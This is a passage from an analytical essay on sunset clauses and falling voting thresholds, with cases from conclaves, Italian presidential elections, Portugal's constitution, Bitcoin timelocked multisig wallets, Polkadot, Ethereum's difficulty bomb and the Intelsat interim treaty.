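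Deadlines have been worse at forcing disclosure. The senators sent the letter that Wyden had bargained for, which asked the government to publish the March ruling within 15 days. The government had not published it by 22 June, and anoni.net reported in December that it was still secret.

Reform seems to have needed both a deadline and an independent source of information. In 2012, Congress had a deadline but the public knew very little, and Congress made no changes. In 2015, Snowden and the appeals court had supplied the information, and the expiry date meant Congress could not leave the phone program as it was. Before the 2024 renewal, Congress had access to published court rulings on FBI misuse and a long report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. A majority of the board recommended that a court approve searches for Americans' messages, and the House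 came within one vote of requiring a warrant.

The grandfathering clause changed this bargaining in 2026. Officials could usually win an extension by warning that the agencies would "go dark". Keith Self, a Republican who voted no on 11 June, called that a myth because the certification would keep the program going. So members who would never have risked an immediate end to the surveillance could let the law expire. The clause made the threat to let the statute expire more credible, but it also meant that expiry would do much less to stop the surveillance.

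To stop an activity on a given date, a legislature has to make the permissions issued under the law expire then, as well as the law itself. It could forbid any certification to run more than, say, 60 days past the statute's expiry, which would leave time to wind down but not nine months. It would also have to decide what happens to the material already collected. Ending the power to collect messages does not delete those already in the agencies' databases, where the searches that Americans object to take place.

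## Majorities that shrink with time: popes, presidents and Portugal's constitution

The deadlines in Texas and Washington gave leverage to whoever could block a renewal, but a falling threshold weakens blockers because they need more votes to stop a change after each drop.

A threshold can fall while an assembly is making a single decision, as in the election of popes and Italian presidents. The assembly might need two thirds to elect someone on the first few ballots and just more than half after that, so the same people vote before and after the drop, usually within days. A threshold can also fall over years or decades as a rule ages, and then the people who finally amend the rule may not be the ones who first wanted to. Portugal's constitution comes closest to this. The two kinds need separate treatment because a majority can easily wait a week for the threshold to drop, but seldom twenty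 years.

### The conclave rule of 1996

A pope traditionally needs two thirds of the cardinals' votes. John Paul II kept that requirement in *Universi Dominici Gregis*, his February 1996 constitution on papal elections, but added a procedure for breaking a deadlock. The cardinals would vote once on the first afternoon and then four times a day. After three days without a result, they would stop for up to a day to pray and talk. Three series of seven ballots would follow, with another pause between series.

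If all of these failed, the Camerlengo, the cardinal in charge, would ask the electors how to proceed, and an absolute majority (more than half) would decide. They could choose to elect the pope by absolute majority, or to vote only on the two leading names from the previous ballot, again by absolute majority. According to AsiaNews' *Benedict XVI decides future popes will always be elected* (2007), the conclave would reach this point on the thirteenth day, at the 33rd or 34th ballot.

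The conclave of 2005 had 115 electors. *Two Third Majority* (2013) reports that a candidate needed 77 votes at first and would have needed 58 after the threshold dropped. On the first day, 39 cardinals could therefore block a candidate, but after the drop it would have taken 58.

Suppose a candidate had 60 firm supporters by the second day. If election always required two thirds, they would have to win over 17 more cardinals or look for someone else. Under the 1996 rule, they could keep voting for him until the thirteenth day, use their own majority to lower the threshold, and elect him. Nobody could stop them from lowering it, because the constitution forbade the electors to change the procedure even if they all agreed. John Paul II had banned cardinals from promising each other their votes, but the 60 would not need a pact. An official read every ballot aloud, so each supporter could tell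 that they had a majority and that the others were holding firm.

The rule therefore weakened the minority from the start. The other 55 could expect to lose eventually, so they had a reason to give in early, and the 60 had little reason to compromise. A long conclave still had drawbacks for the electors, who could not read newspapers, watch television or telephone anyone outside. But Religion News Service (1996) reported that the same document moved them into a compound newly built for the purpose, which was more comfortable than the makeshift rooms of earlier conclaves and made waiting easier.

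Benedict XVI abolished the drop in June 2007. In a short Latin letter (Holy See, 2007), he explained that he did so because many people of authority had petitioned John Paul II to bring back the traditional rule, but he didn't say what worried them. They were most likely concerned about the incentive to wait, though they may also have disliked the prospect of a pope whom nearly half the cardinals had voted against.

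Benedict replaced the drop in the threshold with a run-off. After the same series of failed ballots and a day of prayer, the cardinals choose between the two leading names, and those two men may not vote. The winner still needs two thirds, and Benedict XVI (2013) repeated in *Normas Nonnullas*, shortly before he left office, that this majority is always necessary. Because the threshold never falls, a bare majority gains nothing by holding out. But a little over a third of the voters can block both men for as long as they like.

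Only the conclave of 2005 took place under the 1996 rule, and it elected Benedict on its fourth ballot, some thirty ballots before the required majority could fall. That is weak evidence that the rule had no effect, because a minority that expects to lose on the thirteenth day may give way on the second. This is hard to check because the cardinals must hand over their notes for burning, and the official record goes into a sealed envelope that can be opened only with a pope's permission. The conclaves of 2013 and 2025 met under Benedict's rule and also finished on their second day, so neither rule's method of breaking a deadlock has yet been used.

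### Italy's presidents

Italy has used a falling threshold in thirteen presidential elections, and the vote counts are public. Both houses of parliament meet with delegates from the regions to elect a president by secret ballot for a seven-year term. Article 83 of the constitution requires two thirds of the whole assembly on the first three ballots and an absolute majority from the fourth.

An elector who wants to wait for the threshold to fall can hand in a blank paper. The table gives the number of blank papers on each ballot before the threshold fell. Most of the figures come from *Tutti i numeri dei presidenti* (Ruffa and Pecorari, 2015), a handbook by former parliamentary staff. The figure for the third ballot of 2013 comes from Giurcost's *Risultati delle votazioni*, and the figure for the third ballot of 2022 comes from Blitz Quotidiano.

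| Year | President | Blank votes on ballots 1, 2 and 3 | Winning ballot | Votes won | Two thirds of the assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Einaudi | 56, 40, 333 | 4th | 518 | 600 |
| 1955 | Gronchi | 89, 332, 195 | 4th | 658 | 562 |
| 1962 | Segni | 43, 65, 46 | 9th | 443 | 570 |
| 1964 | Saragat | 39, 34, 32 | 21st | 646 | 642 |
| 1971 | Leone | 57, 77, 62 | 23rd | 518 | 672 |
| 1978 | Pertini | 79, 48, 48 | 16th | 832 | 674 |
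| 1985 | Cossiga | 141 | 1st | 752 | 674 |
| 1992 | Scalfaro | 45, 46, 32 | 16th | 672 | 676 |
| 1999 | Ciampi | 55 | 1st | 707 | 674 |
| 2006 | Napolitano | 438, 724, 770 | 4th | 543 | 673 |
| 2013 | Napolitano | 104, 418, 465 | 6th | 738 | 672 |
| 2015 | Mattarella | 538, 531, 513 | 4th | 665 | 673 |
| 2022 | Mattarella | 672, 527, 412 | 8th | 759 | 673 |

No Italian president has ever won on the second or third ballot. Cossiga and Ciampi won on the first because the government parties and the main opposition had agreed on them beforehand. Four others won on the fourth ballot, as soon as the threshold dropped. The news agency AGI (2022) reported that six of the first twelve elections ran past the fourth ballot, and Mattarella's second election, a few days after that report, made it seven of thirteen.

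The clearest case of a party waiting for the threshold to fall is the first, the election of Luigi Einaudi in 1948. On the morning of 11 May, Einaudi, the Christian Democrats' candidate, received 462 votes on the third ballot. That was far short of the 600, or two thirds, he needed then, but more than the 451 he would need that evening. The Communists and Socialists had cast blank ballots but were willing to vote for him. The Communist leader, Palmiro Togliatti, asked for a pause to reach an agreement, which would have given Einaudi well over two thirds. The Christian Democrats refused because they had just won a general election and wanted no help from the left in choosing the head of state. They elected Einaudi without it eight hours later.

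In 2006 the centre-left had a small majority. The opposition offered it a list of acceptable names, none of them from the Democrats of the Left, the largest party in the centre-left coalition. The centre-left rejected the list and chose Giorgio Napolitano, a member of that party. Centre-left electors handed in blank papers on the first ballot, and the opposition did the same on the next two. Ruffa and Pecorari record that Napolitano got 16 votes on the third ballot and 543 on the fourth, all from his own side. Sergio Mattarella's total rose from 4 to 665 between the same two ballots in 2015.

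Blank votes are an imperfect measure of this, however. Most of those on the third ballot in 1948 came from the opposition, not from the majority that was waiting for the threshold to drop. Parties can also wait by voting for one of their own members who has no chance of winning, as several did in 1992, which leaves few blank votes. Blanks never reached a tenth of the votes on a third ballot between 1962 and 1992, but they have always been above 40% since 2006. In 2022 they were numerous because neither coalition had a candidate it could elect, even after the threshold dropped.

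Lowering the threshold often failed to end the deadlock. With three or more blocs in the assembly, no candidate may be able to win even half the votes. In 1971 the Christian Democrats were so divided that they abstained on most ballots for ten days. When they finally put forward Giovanni Leone, he fell one vote short. He won the next morning, Christmas Eve, with the help of the neo-fascist party. In 1992 the deadlock ended only after the Mafia murdered the judge Giovanni Falcone while the voting was under way.

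The lower threshold did not always produce a narrow victory. Of the eleven presidents who won on the fourth ballot or later, five had more than two thirds of the assembly behind them anyway, and Scalfaro, and Mattarella in 2015, each came within eight votes of two thirds. Parties with enough votes to elect a president alone sometimes prefer wider support, particularly when they can't count on their own members in a secret ballot.

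### When a majority prefers to wait

Let *A* be what the majority's own choice is worth to it, and *B* what it would get from the best compromise it could pass today. Leaving the matter open costs *c* a day, and the threshold drops in *T* days. If the majority is sure to hold together, it does better to wait whenever

*A* − *B* > *cT*.

If it holds together only with probability *p*, and can still fall back on the compromise otherwise, the condition becomes *p*(*A* − *B*) > *cT*.

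In Italy the right-hand side is close to zero. The fourth ballot came less than two days after the first in both 1948 and 2006. During the voting, the outgoing president is usually still in office, or the president of the Senate stands in. By waiting, the majority gains a head of state of its own choosing for seven years. A cardinal would have had to wait longer, and in seclusion, but a pope normally serves for life.

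The weak point of waiting is *p*, as the centre-left discovered in 2013. Its leader, Pier Luigi Bersani, had agreed with Silvio Berlusconi on a joint candidate, Franco Marini. Marini received 521 votes on the first ballot, 214 fewer than his backers nominally had. That total would have won on the fourth ballot, which required only 504, but much of Bersani's own party had rebelled against the deal, so he dropped Marini. The party then cast blank votes until the threshold fell and tried to elect Romano Prodi on its own. About a hundred of its members secretly deserted Prodi, who got 395 votes, and Bersani announced his resignation. Two ballots later, the large parties fell back on the 87-year-old Napolitano, who had meant to retire.

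The two-thirds rule has directly stopped a majority only twice, when Einaudi and Marini each won more than half the assembly on an early ballot but fell short of two-thirds. Einaudi's majority had to wait only until that evening. Drafters who want the early ballots to force a compromise have to make the wait longer or more unpleasant, but this also makes any real deadlock last longer.

### Portugal's five years

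In Portugal the threshold depends on how long ago parliament last revised the constitution. Article 284 lets parliament revise it once five years have passed since it published the last ordinary revision. Before then, parliament can revise it only if four fifths of all its members agree to take up extraordinary revision powers.

Under Article 286 of Portugal's constitution, every amendment needs the votes of two thirds of all members, whenever parliament passes it. During the first five years, parliament also needs a four-fifths vote to open a revision. The majority for amendments therefore stays the same, but the practical effect is similar to lowering it from four fifths to two thirds. In a parliament of 230 members, 47 can prevent a revision during the five years, and 77 can defeat an amendment afterwards. A coalition with between 154 and 183 seats has to wait until the five years are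 over.

Some rules for revising Portugal's constitution do not change with time. Article 288 requires every revision to respect principles including the republican form of government, the separation of church and state, and elections by secret ballot. Parliament may not revise the constitution during a state of siege or emergency, which keeps a government from using a crisis to rewrite it. The president cannot refuse to sign a revision that has passed.

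*The 2021 International Review of Constitutional Reform* counts seven revisions of Portugal's constitution in the 45 years after a constituent assembly adopted it in 1976. Four were ordinary revisions, in 1982, 1989, 1997 and 2004. The other three came less than five years after an ordinary revision, so they needed a four-fifths vote. Parliament passed them in 1992 to prepare for the Maastricht Treaty, in 2001 to prepare for the International Criminal Court, and in 2005 to allow a referendum on a European treaty.

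The higher threshold evidently did little to obstruct urgent revisions. On each of those three occasions the Socialists and the Social Democrats, the two largest parties, together held more than four fifths of the seats. They could therefore revise the constitution together in any year, and even after five years a revision usually required their agreement. The ordinary revisions came about seven or eight years apart. Drafting takes time, so the parties may still have begun as soon as the rules allowed, but these dates don't suggest that a frustrated coalition was waiting for the five years to pass.

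The two-thirds requirement, which never falls, delayed change more. The 1976 constitution committed Portugal to nationalised industry. In 1982 the governing centre-right coalition and the Socialists joined to abolish the Council of the Revolution, through which the army supervised politics. But according to the history of the constitution on doc.surf, reformers did not yet have the two thirds needed to change the economic clauses, many of which governments were ignoring. The revision of 1989 allowed privatisation. Ignoring clauses that are still in force is an unattractive way out of a deadlock, because governments learn that they may disregard the constitution.

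Portugal's parliament has been able to begin a new revision without a four-fifths majority since July 2009, five years after the last ordinary revision, but by 2021 no further revision had followed. A lower threshold makes a change possible, but someone still has to want it enough to gather the votes.

### A threshold that falls smoothly

Portugal's requirement falls once and then stops. Drafters could instead let a threshold sink a little every year towards a floor, and software that guards shared funds can already lower the number of signatures it requires on a timetable. A simple formula for a smooth decline is

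*q*(*t*) = *q*₁ + (*q*₀ − *q*₁)e^(−*kt*)

where *q*(*t*) is the share of votes needed after *t* years, *q*₀ is the starting threshold, *q*₁ is the floor and *k* sets the speed. It is easier to think in terms of the half-life *h*, the time in which the distance to the floor halves. Then *k* is ln 2 divided by *h*.

Take a rule that needs 90% at first, with a floor of 50% and a half-life of ten years, so that *k* is about 0.069. The distance to the floor is 40 points at the start, 20 after ten years and 10 after twenty. The threshold is therefore 70% after ten years and 60% after twenty, when a coalition of 60% can act. In general a coalition with a share *s* of the votes has to wait

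*T* = *h* × log₂((*q*₀ − *q*₁)/(*s* − *q*₁))

years. That is about four years for a coalition of 80%, thirty for one of 55%, and 53 for one of 51%. A coalition of exactly half waits for ever, since the threshold approaches the floor without reaching it.

The threshold falls fastest at the beginning, which partly answers the objection that a falling threshold protects a rule most when it is new and untested. But for the first four years, a fifth of the voters can still block the correction of an obvious mistake. The floor matters even more than the speed of the decline. If drafters raise the floor to 60%, a coalition of 70% waits about sixteen years instead of ten, and a coalition of 60% can never act. Portugal's floor of two thirds gives a third of parliament a permanent veto.

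Waiting is much less attractive here than in an Italian election. Suppose a coalition of 60% must choose between passing a compromise now, worth *b* per year to it, and waiting *T* years to pass its own version, worth *a* per year. If it values a dollar next year at 95 cents today, waiting is better only if 0.95^*T* × *a* is greater than *b*. With twenty years to go, 0.95^*T* is 0.36, so the coalition's own version has to be worth nearly three times as much as the compromise. If there is only an even chance that the coalition will still command 60% by then, and it gets nothing otherwise, its version has to be worth more than five times as much. That doubt is reasonable over twenty years, since many of its members will have died, retired or changed their minds.

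As the date approaches, the minority has to offer more to keep such a coalition from waiting. Leaving aside the risk that the coalition breaks up, the minority must offer at least 36% of what the coalition wants at first, 60% after ten years and 77% after fifteen. A minority that foresees this may prefer to settle early, while its veto still gives it bargaining power, and a majority has some reason to accept. An abrupt drop in the threshold after twenty years would change the offers in the same way if everyone could see it coming, but a smooth decline lets larger coalitions act sooner.

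All of this depends on whether an amendment restarts the clock. If it does not, the majority loses nothing by accepting a compromise now, because it can still replace it once the threshold has fallen. But when the threshold nears one half, each new majority can also undo the last one's work, and the rule is no more secure than an ordinary law. In Portugal, every ordinary revision starts a new five-year period, while an extraordinary one does not. This gives a new settlement some protection, but a coalition that accepts half of what it wants in an ordinary revision then needs a four-fifths majority to reopen the matter within those five years.

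## Signature requirements that fall automatically in software

Portugal's amendment threshold falls on schedule only because politicians follow the constitution. Joint owners of cryptocurrency can have software lower their signature requirement automatically.

A bitcoin owner controls the money with a private key, a secret number that produces digital signatures. Anyone who has the key can spend the money, and if the owner loses the only copy, nobody can. Owners who find this too risky can use a multisignature wallet, which has several keys. A 2-of-3 wallet, for example, needs signatures from any two of its three keys. The computers that keep Bitcoin's records reject any payment that lacks the required signatures, so the owners don't need a bank or court to enforce the rule.

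A timelock is a condition that a payment can meet only after a certain time. *BIP 65* (Todd, 2014), a proposal that added such conditions to Bitcoin, describes two business partners, Alice and Bob, who must both sign to spend their firm's money. In case one of them is hit by a bus, they give their lawyer, Lenny, a key that works only after three months. After that, Lenny and either partner can spend the money together. The delay prevents Lenny from conspiring with one partner to rob the other during the first three months. He could still do so afterwards, so if both partners are well, they should move the money to a new wallet before the three months end.

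### From four signatures to one

In Bitcoin, a short program called a script sets the conditions for spending coins. In *tests*, the pseudonymous developer mjdietzx (2023) wrote an example script with a falling threshold, which the maintainers of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, accepted in February 2025. The script lists seven conditions, and a payment must meet four of them. Four are signatures, each from a different key, and the other three are each that a set date has passed.

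Before the first date, only signatures can count, so all four key holders must sign. Once that date passes, it counts as one of the four conditions, and any three signatures meet the rest. After the second date, two signatures are enough, and after the third, one is enough. In general, a payment that must meet *k* conditions needs *k* − *d* signatures after *d* dates have passed.

The number of dates therefore determines the lowest number of signatures the script will ever require. With a fourth date, the script would eventually require no signature, and anyone could take the coins. *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 379*, which specifies the language used in the example, calls scripts that work without a signature insecure.

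The developer's test attempts a payment with each reduced number of signatures shortly before the date when that number becomes enough, and checks that the software rejects it. It then adds blocks (the batches in which Bitcoin records payments, about one every ten minutes) until the date arrives, and the same payment succeeds. For real wallets, mjdietzx suggested dates about four years apart.

Smart Vaults' *Decaying Multisig* gives two reasons to want such a wallet. An owner who loses a key can recover the money by waiting until fewer signatures are required. A company's board can also avoid deadlock by requiring, for example, 67% of its signers at first and 51% later, so that a few of them cannot block spending forever. A majority may, however, wait for the lower threshold rather than compromise, as in an Italian presidential election.

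Letting the threshold fall below half is more dangerous in a shared wallet than in an assembly. If a minority amends a law, the majority can amend it back. But once a wallet requires only one signature, the first holder to sign can take all the money, and the others cannot reverse the payment.

### Restarting the clock

The dates in the 4-of-4 example are absolute timelocks, which expire at a fixed time or block number whatever the owners do. A relative timelock starts running when the payment into the wallet is confirmed on the Bitcoin blockchain. *BIP 112* (BtcDrak, Friedenbach and Lombrozo, 2015) describes a wallet that needs two of three signatures for the first 30 days after that confirmation and then only Alice's.

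Moving the coins restarts a relative timelock, even if the owners send them straight back to an identical wallet. Poinsot, who worked on the timelock-based wallet Liana, explains that owners have to use their coins or "refresh" them regularly to keep the easier spending conditions from becoming available. Because a relative timelock tests for inactivity, it works well for lost keys but less well for disputes. A group that agrees on routine payments may keep restarting the clock and never reach the lower signature requirement that would settle its one serious disagreement.

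Relative timelocks are also short. *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 68* limits them to 65,535 blocks, or about a year and a quarter, so a threshold meant to fall over a generation needs absolute dates. To postpone an absolute date, the owners must move the coins to a new wallet with later dates, which takes as many signatures as any other payment. If one holder of a 4-of-4 wallet refuses to sign, none of the four can postpone the drop in the threshold.

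Some designs make postponement much easier. In *Is there a good standard for time-decaying multisigs?*, a developer on an Ethereum forum asked for a wallet that requires two of three signatures until a time *T* and one of three afterwards, with any signer able to move *T* later. This works well for one person with three keys. As long as the owner keeps postponing *T*, the wallet is as safe as an ordinary two-of-three wallet. If the owner loses two keys, the third is enough to use the wallet after *T*, provided nobody else has a copy of any key.

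The same design has a different effect when each key belongs to a different person. In a 2-of-3 wallet, each holder can stop the others from waiting for *T* and taking everything, while any two who agree can still spend. But in a 4-of-4 wallet, a holder who blocks a payment could also postpone the drop to three signatures forever. The threshold would fall only if that holder died, lost the key or gave up, so the design would no longer remedy deadlock.

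A falling threshold can end deadlock only if postponing the drop takes more people than blocking a payment. In a 4-of-4 wallet, one person can block a payment, so postponing the drop must take at least two.

Poinsot found a similar problem in OP_VAULT, a proposed Bitcoin instruction that would start the clock only when somebody asked to recover the coins. In his example, a spouse and child can inherit together after a year, and a notary can replace either of them three months later if they disagree. In the simplest version, any party could keep restarting the recovery so that no timelock expired. He suggested a clumsier script that combines both stages into one process that nobody could restart.

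### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose a wallet has three keys, and the owner has a 5% chance of losing each one over some period. The owner keeps all three with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%, and at least two with probability 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or 99.3%. If a thief has a 2% chance of stealing each key, the same calculation gives the risk of theft.

| Signatures needed | Owner can still spend | Thief can spend |
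|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 85.7% | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | 0.12% |
| 1 of 3 | 99.99% | 5.9% |

Lowering the requirement from three signatures to two multiplies the risk of theft by about 150, but it is still worthwhile because the risk of being locked out falls from 14.3% to 0.7%. Lowering it further to one does more harm than good, at least at first, because it removes almost all of the remaining 0.7% but adds nearly six percentage points to the risk of theft.

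The trade-off changes as keys get lost. If the chance of losing each key rises to 40% over many years, the owner has a 64.8% chance of still being able to spend under 2-of-3 and a 93.6% chance under 1-of-3, so a 5.9% risk of theft is then worth accepting.

These figures assume that each key is lost or stolen independently of the others, but keys in the same building can burn in the same fire. If there is a 1% chance that a single burglary or software flaw exposes all three keys, the risk of theft under 3-of-3 is about 1%, more than a thousand times the figure in the table.

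Requiring more signatures also gives little protection if every signer relies on the same faulty check. Liquid, a network that issues tokens backed by bitcoin, keeps that bitcoin in a wallet that needs signatures from 11 of 15 operators. If each key has an independent 2% risk of theft, the chance of a thief getting 11 of them is below one in a quadrillion. But in September 2026 hackers took about $320 million, according to Gizmodo's *Hackers Drain $320 Million From Bitcoin's Liquid Network*. *Liquid hack* (Narula, 2026) explains that a bug let them create about 4,000 tokens, and that nobody compromised any of the operators' signing keys.

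Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, ask when the best threshold falls over time. Let *p* be the chance that the owner can still gather enough signatures, and *q* the chance that an attacker can. If both can, the model gives the owner an even chance of keeping the money. On average, then, the owner keeps the share

*p*(1 − *q*/2)

of the funds. Lowering the threshold raises both *p* and *q*, and the best threshold makes this share as large as possible.

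In the model, the owner's access decays over time, which multiplies *p* by e^(−*λt*). This factor is the same at every threshold, so it does not change which one is best. Ray and Saraswathi conclude that owners losing their keys does not by itself justify a falling threshold. If the attacker's access decays too, *q* shrinks, a low threshold becomes less dangerous, and the best threshold falls. With the values they use to graph expected losses, it falls from about 77% of the keys to about 63% by the time *q* has shrunk by a fifth. If attackers gain access over time instead, perhaps because each use of a key exposes it, the best threshold can rise.

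The conclusion about owners depends on the model's assumption that lowering the threshold cannot restore lost access. But real owners lose keys one at a time, and a lower threshold helps them. By the model's own measure, the owner in the example above starts out better off with 2-of-3. Once the chance of losing each key reaches 40%, however, the owner keeps on average 65% of the money under 2-of-3 and 91% under 1-of-3, with the same risk of theft. So key loss alone can justify a falling threshold.

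The model also treats *p* and *q* as independent. A reader of the forum version, also called *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, objected that both depend on the same set of keys. The two researchers agreed that this was strictly true and left it for later work.

### Polkadot's falling curves

Software can also lower the threshold for a public vote. Polkadot is a blockchain network whose token holders vote on changes to its software and on spending from its treasury. *Polkadot OpenGov* (Wood, 2022) set out its present voting system, in which a proposal must pass two tests, approval and support. Approval is the share of votes cast that are in favour, with extra weight for people who agree to lock up their tokens for longer. Support is the share of all eligible tokens that are used to vote in favour. Both requirements fall during a 28-day decision period, but the approval requirement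 never drops below 50%. The system rejects any proposal that has not passed by the end.

The strictest requirements apply to proposals that could change anything in the network. Polkadot Wiki's *Polkadot OpenGov Origins* reports that such a proposal needs 48.2% support and more than 93.5% approval at the end of the first day. The support requirement then falls in a straight line, to 25% on day 14 and almost nothing on day 28. A proposal backed by 10% of all tokens therefore meets the support requirement after about 22 days, though it also needs enough approval to pass.

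This schedule addresses apathy more than disagreement. Opponents who hold half the voting weight can defeat a proposal on the last day as easily as on the first. People who don't vote can obstruct a proposal early on, when the support requirement is high, but their absence has little effect by the end. A small, active group can then make a very large change if nobody else votes.

Wood included some protection against last-minute votes. Voting opens before the decision period starts, and a proposal must keep meeting both requirements for a set time before it passes, so opponents have a chance to respond if a large holder votes late. But votes are proportional to tokens, so the richest holders who take part have the most power, whether or not they care about the network's interests.

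### Ethereum's difficulty bomb

Ethereum's developers built a timed threat to the whole network into its software. Until 2022, Ethereum relied on miners, who competed to solve computing puzzles for the right to add the next block and earn a reward. The software adjusted the difficulty of the puzzles so that a new block appeared about every 14 seconds. The developers planned to replace this system with proof of stake, in which people who deposit coins take over the miners' work. Miners would lose their rewards under the new system, so they had a reason to keep running the old software.

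In 2015 the developers therefore added the difficulty bomb, extra difficulty that doubled every 100,000 blocks, or about every 16 days at normal speed. At first it was too small to notice. Unless the people running the network installed new software, the bomb would eventually slow it almost to a standstill, a default that hardly anyone could prefer.

Proof of stake took far longer than planned, and the developers postponed the bomb six times.

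| Date | Upgrade | Extra delay (blocks) | Main changes besides the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Byzantium | 3,000,000 | Miners' reward cut from 5 to 3 ether a block; technical changes |
| February 2019 | Constantinople | 2,000,000 | Reward cut from 3 to 2 ether; technical changes |
| January 2020 | Muir Glacier | 4,000,000 | None |
| August 2021 | London | 700,000 | New system of transaction fees |
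| December 2021 | Arrow Glacier | 1,000,000 | None |
| June 2022 | Gray Glacier | 700,000 | None |

Ethereum switched to proof of stake on 15 September 2022, which ended mining and made the bomb irrelevant. By then the delays totaled 11.4 million blocks, or about five years.

The bomb did not make proof of stake arrive on time. When the replacement wasn't ready, the developers had little choice but to postpone the bomb, and three of the six upgrades that did so changed nothing else. One of those three, Muir Glacier, came less than a month after another upgrade because the developers had misjudged when the slowdown would start. By then postponement had become routine, much like the short extensions of Section 702.

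The early deadlines did create some pressure to upgrade. Before the first postponement, blocks were taking about twice as long as normal, so everyone had to agree on new software soon. The developers put cuts in the miners' reward into the same upgrades, and miners who refused the cuts would have been left on a network that was slowing toward a halt. But Ethereum carried out four more major upgrades between 2023 and 2025 without a difficulty bomb, which suggests that it didn't need one to keep changing.

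The difficulty bomb also could not bind people who were willing to write their own software. Ethereum Classic, which had split from Ethereum in 2016, removed the bomb in 2018. Some miners who rejected proof of stake in 2022 started a rival network, EthereumPoW, and removed the bomb there too.

### What the clock cannot check

A timelock avoids the problem Oklahomans have had with their convention question, which the legislature must schedule. The software lowers the signature requirement automatically, as long as the people operating the network keep the rules the timelock depends on.

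A dispute in 2026 showed how those rules might change. *tests* (mjdietzx, 2026) proposed a more private version of the 4-of-4 wallet, which the maintainers had not yet accepted in late November. Its falling threshold used an instruction that *BIP 110* (Ohm, 2025) proposed banning for a year, along with several ways of storing data unrelated to payments. The ban had a sunset clause, to leave time for a better solution, and a grandfathering clause that exempted coins already in wallets. If it had taken effect, people who put coins into the new kind of wallet during that year and then lost a key might have had to wait for the ban to expire.

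The ban failed in August. According to Murch (2026), miners signalled readiness for it in just under 2.5% of blocks, and its supporters' separate chain gained two blocks while the main one gained 134. The timelocks were safe because almost nobody running Bitcoin wanted the change.

Even if the timer is reliable, the software cannot check whether the people who gain power when it expires are the right ones. A missing signature looks the same whether the keyholder has died, lost the key or refused to sign, and a stolen key produces valid signatures. The designers have to choose at the start whose keys will be enough once the requirement has fallen, and the software applies that choice even if the reason for it no longer applies.

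In 2020, some coins in Liquid's 11-of-15 wallet could briefly be spent with two of three emergency keys, all held by Blockstream, the company that developed Liquid. The keys were a fallback in case the network stopped working, and they were meant to work only if nobody refreshed the coins before a timelock expired. *Patching the Liquid Timelock Issue* (Back, 2020) explains that mismatched settings caused the software to refresh some coins shortly after the timelock expired instead of before. Blockstream knew about the fault but had put off fixing it, partly because the sums involved were small, and pandemic lockdowns then made the repair harder.

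In June 2020 the timelock expired on 870 bitcoin in the Liquid network, worth about $8 million. Back said the lapse lasted 40 minutes, while the developer who made it public told CoinDesk it lasted about an hour (*Blockstream's Liquid Network Sent $8M in BTC Unsafely, Says Bitcoin Developer*). During that time, two emergency keys belonging to one company could have moved the coins, which normally took 11 operators, even though the network had never stopped. Nobody used the keys, and the network refreshed the coins without anyone stepping in.

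## Interim treaties, from Intelsat to proposed agreements on AI

Bitcoin's software lowers a signature requirement on a set date whether or not the owners cooperate. Governments that promise to replace a temporary treaty by a certain date have no such mechanism, and usually no court can make them keep the promise. Whether they keep it depends on what each would lose by missing the date.

Governments did keep a promise of this kind with Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites. They founded it in 1964 under an interim agreement that gave the United States most of the votes, and nine years later replaced that agreement with one that ended the US majority. A January 2026 draft treaty for building AGI is modelled on Intelsat.

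### Why a temporary treaty was quick to sign

In August 1962 the US Congress provided for a private company, COMSAT, to set up a satellite system with other countries. Nobody had yet discussed the idea with those countries, but they signed an interim agreement only two years later. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar 2025) gives several reasons for the speed. The American government wanted a quick success in the space race. It also wanted to act before the telephone company AT&T, whose planned system would have served mainly rich countries. It kept the United Nations out and negotiated with a few allies. Because the agreement was temporary, the negotiators could postpone the hardest disagreements.

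Both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which gave them a reason to leave the permanent terms for later. The United States got control while members made the early choices it cared about most, such as the type of satellite. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They got a promise of new talks at a time when they would probably be stronger. American negotiators regarded this promise as what they had to give in exchange for control, and they tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

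The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave members votes in proportion to their share of the costs. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them. Since the founders' shares shrank proportionally as others joined, the American share could not fall below 0.83 × 61%, or about 50.6%.

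The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and launches, required 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, which at first meant 73.5 out of 100. None of these decisions could pass without the United States, because the other members had only 39 votes in all. The United States also needed support from Europe, because Canada, Australia and Japan together could add only 8.5 votes to its 61.

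For some of these decisions, the margin dropped from 12.5 votes to 8.5 if members had not agreed within 60 days. This small falling threshold weakened the Europeans in particular, because after 60 days the United States could go ahead with only Canada, Australia and Japan, at least until new members diluted their votes. But Hadshar reports that members took most decisions unanimously.

The agreement also set a timetable for its own replacement. A report on permanent arrangements was due to members by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The members were to try to have a definitive agreement in force by 1 January 1970. If they missed that date, the interim agreement stayed in force until they replaced it. This default favored the United States and COMSAT, which held the American share and managed the system.

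### How the United States gave up its majority

The talks opened in Washington in February 1969. In *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, Seavey (1985) recorded the recollections of the diplomat who led the American delegation for most of the talks. The delegation's first chairman, Leonard Marks, had thought one meeting would be enough, but the talks took 27 months. According to the U.S. government's *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, the American opening position was to keep COMSAT as manager "at least for the present". The other members wanted an international organisation not run by one country's company. In 1970 Japan and Australia put together a compromise that settled many of the disputes, and negotiators agreed on the rest in May 1971.

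The interim agreement was to end when its replacement took effect, but it set no date for that. COMSAT's *Accession, Supersession and Buy-Out Under the Definitive Arrangements* (1969) pointed out this gap shortly before the conference. The definitive text, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), required ratification by two thirds of the interim members, together holding two thirds of the cost shares. The United States still held more than half of those shares, so it could have prevented its own loss of power by not ratifying. The text also had to take effect within 18 months of opening for signature on 20 August 1971. It did so on 12 February 1973, eight days before the deadline.

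| | Interim agreement (1964) | Definitive agreement (1973) |
|---|---|---|
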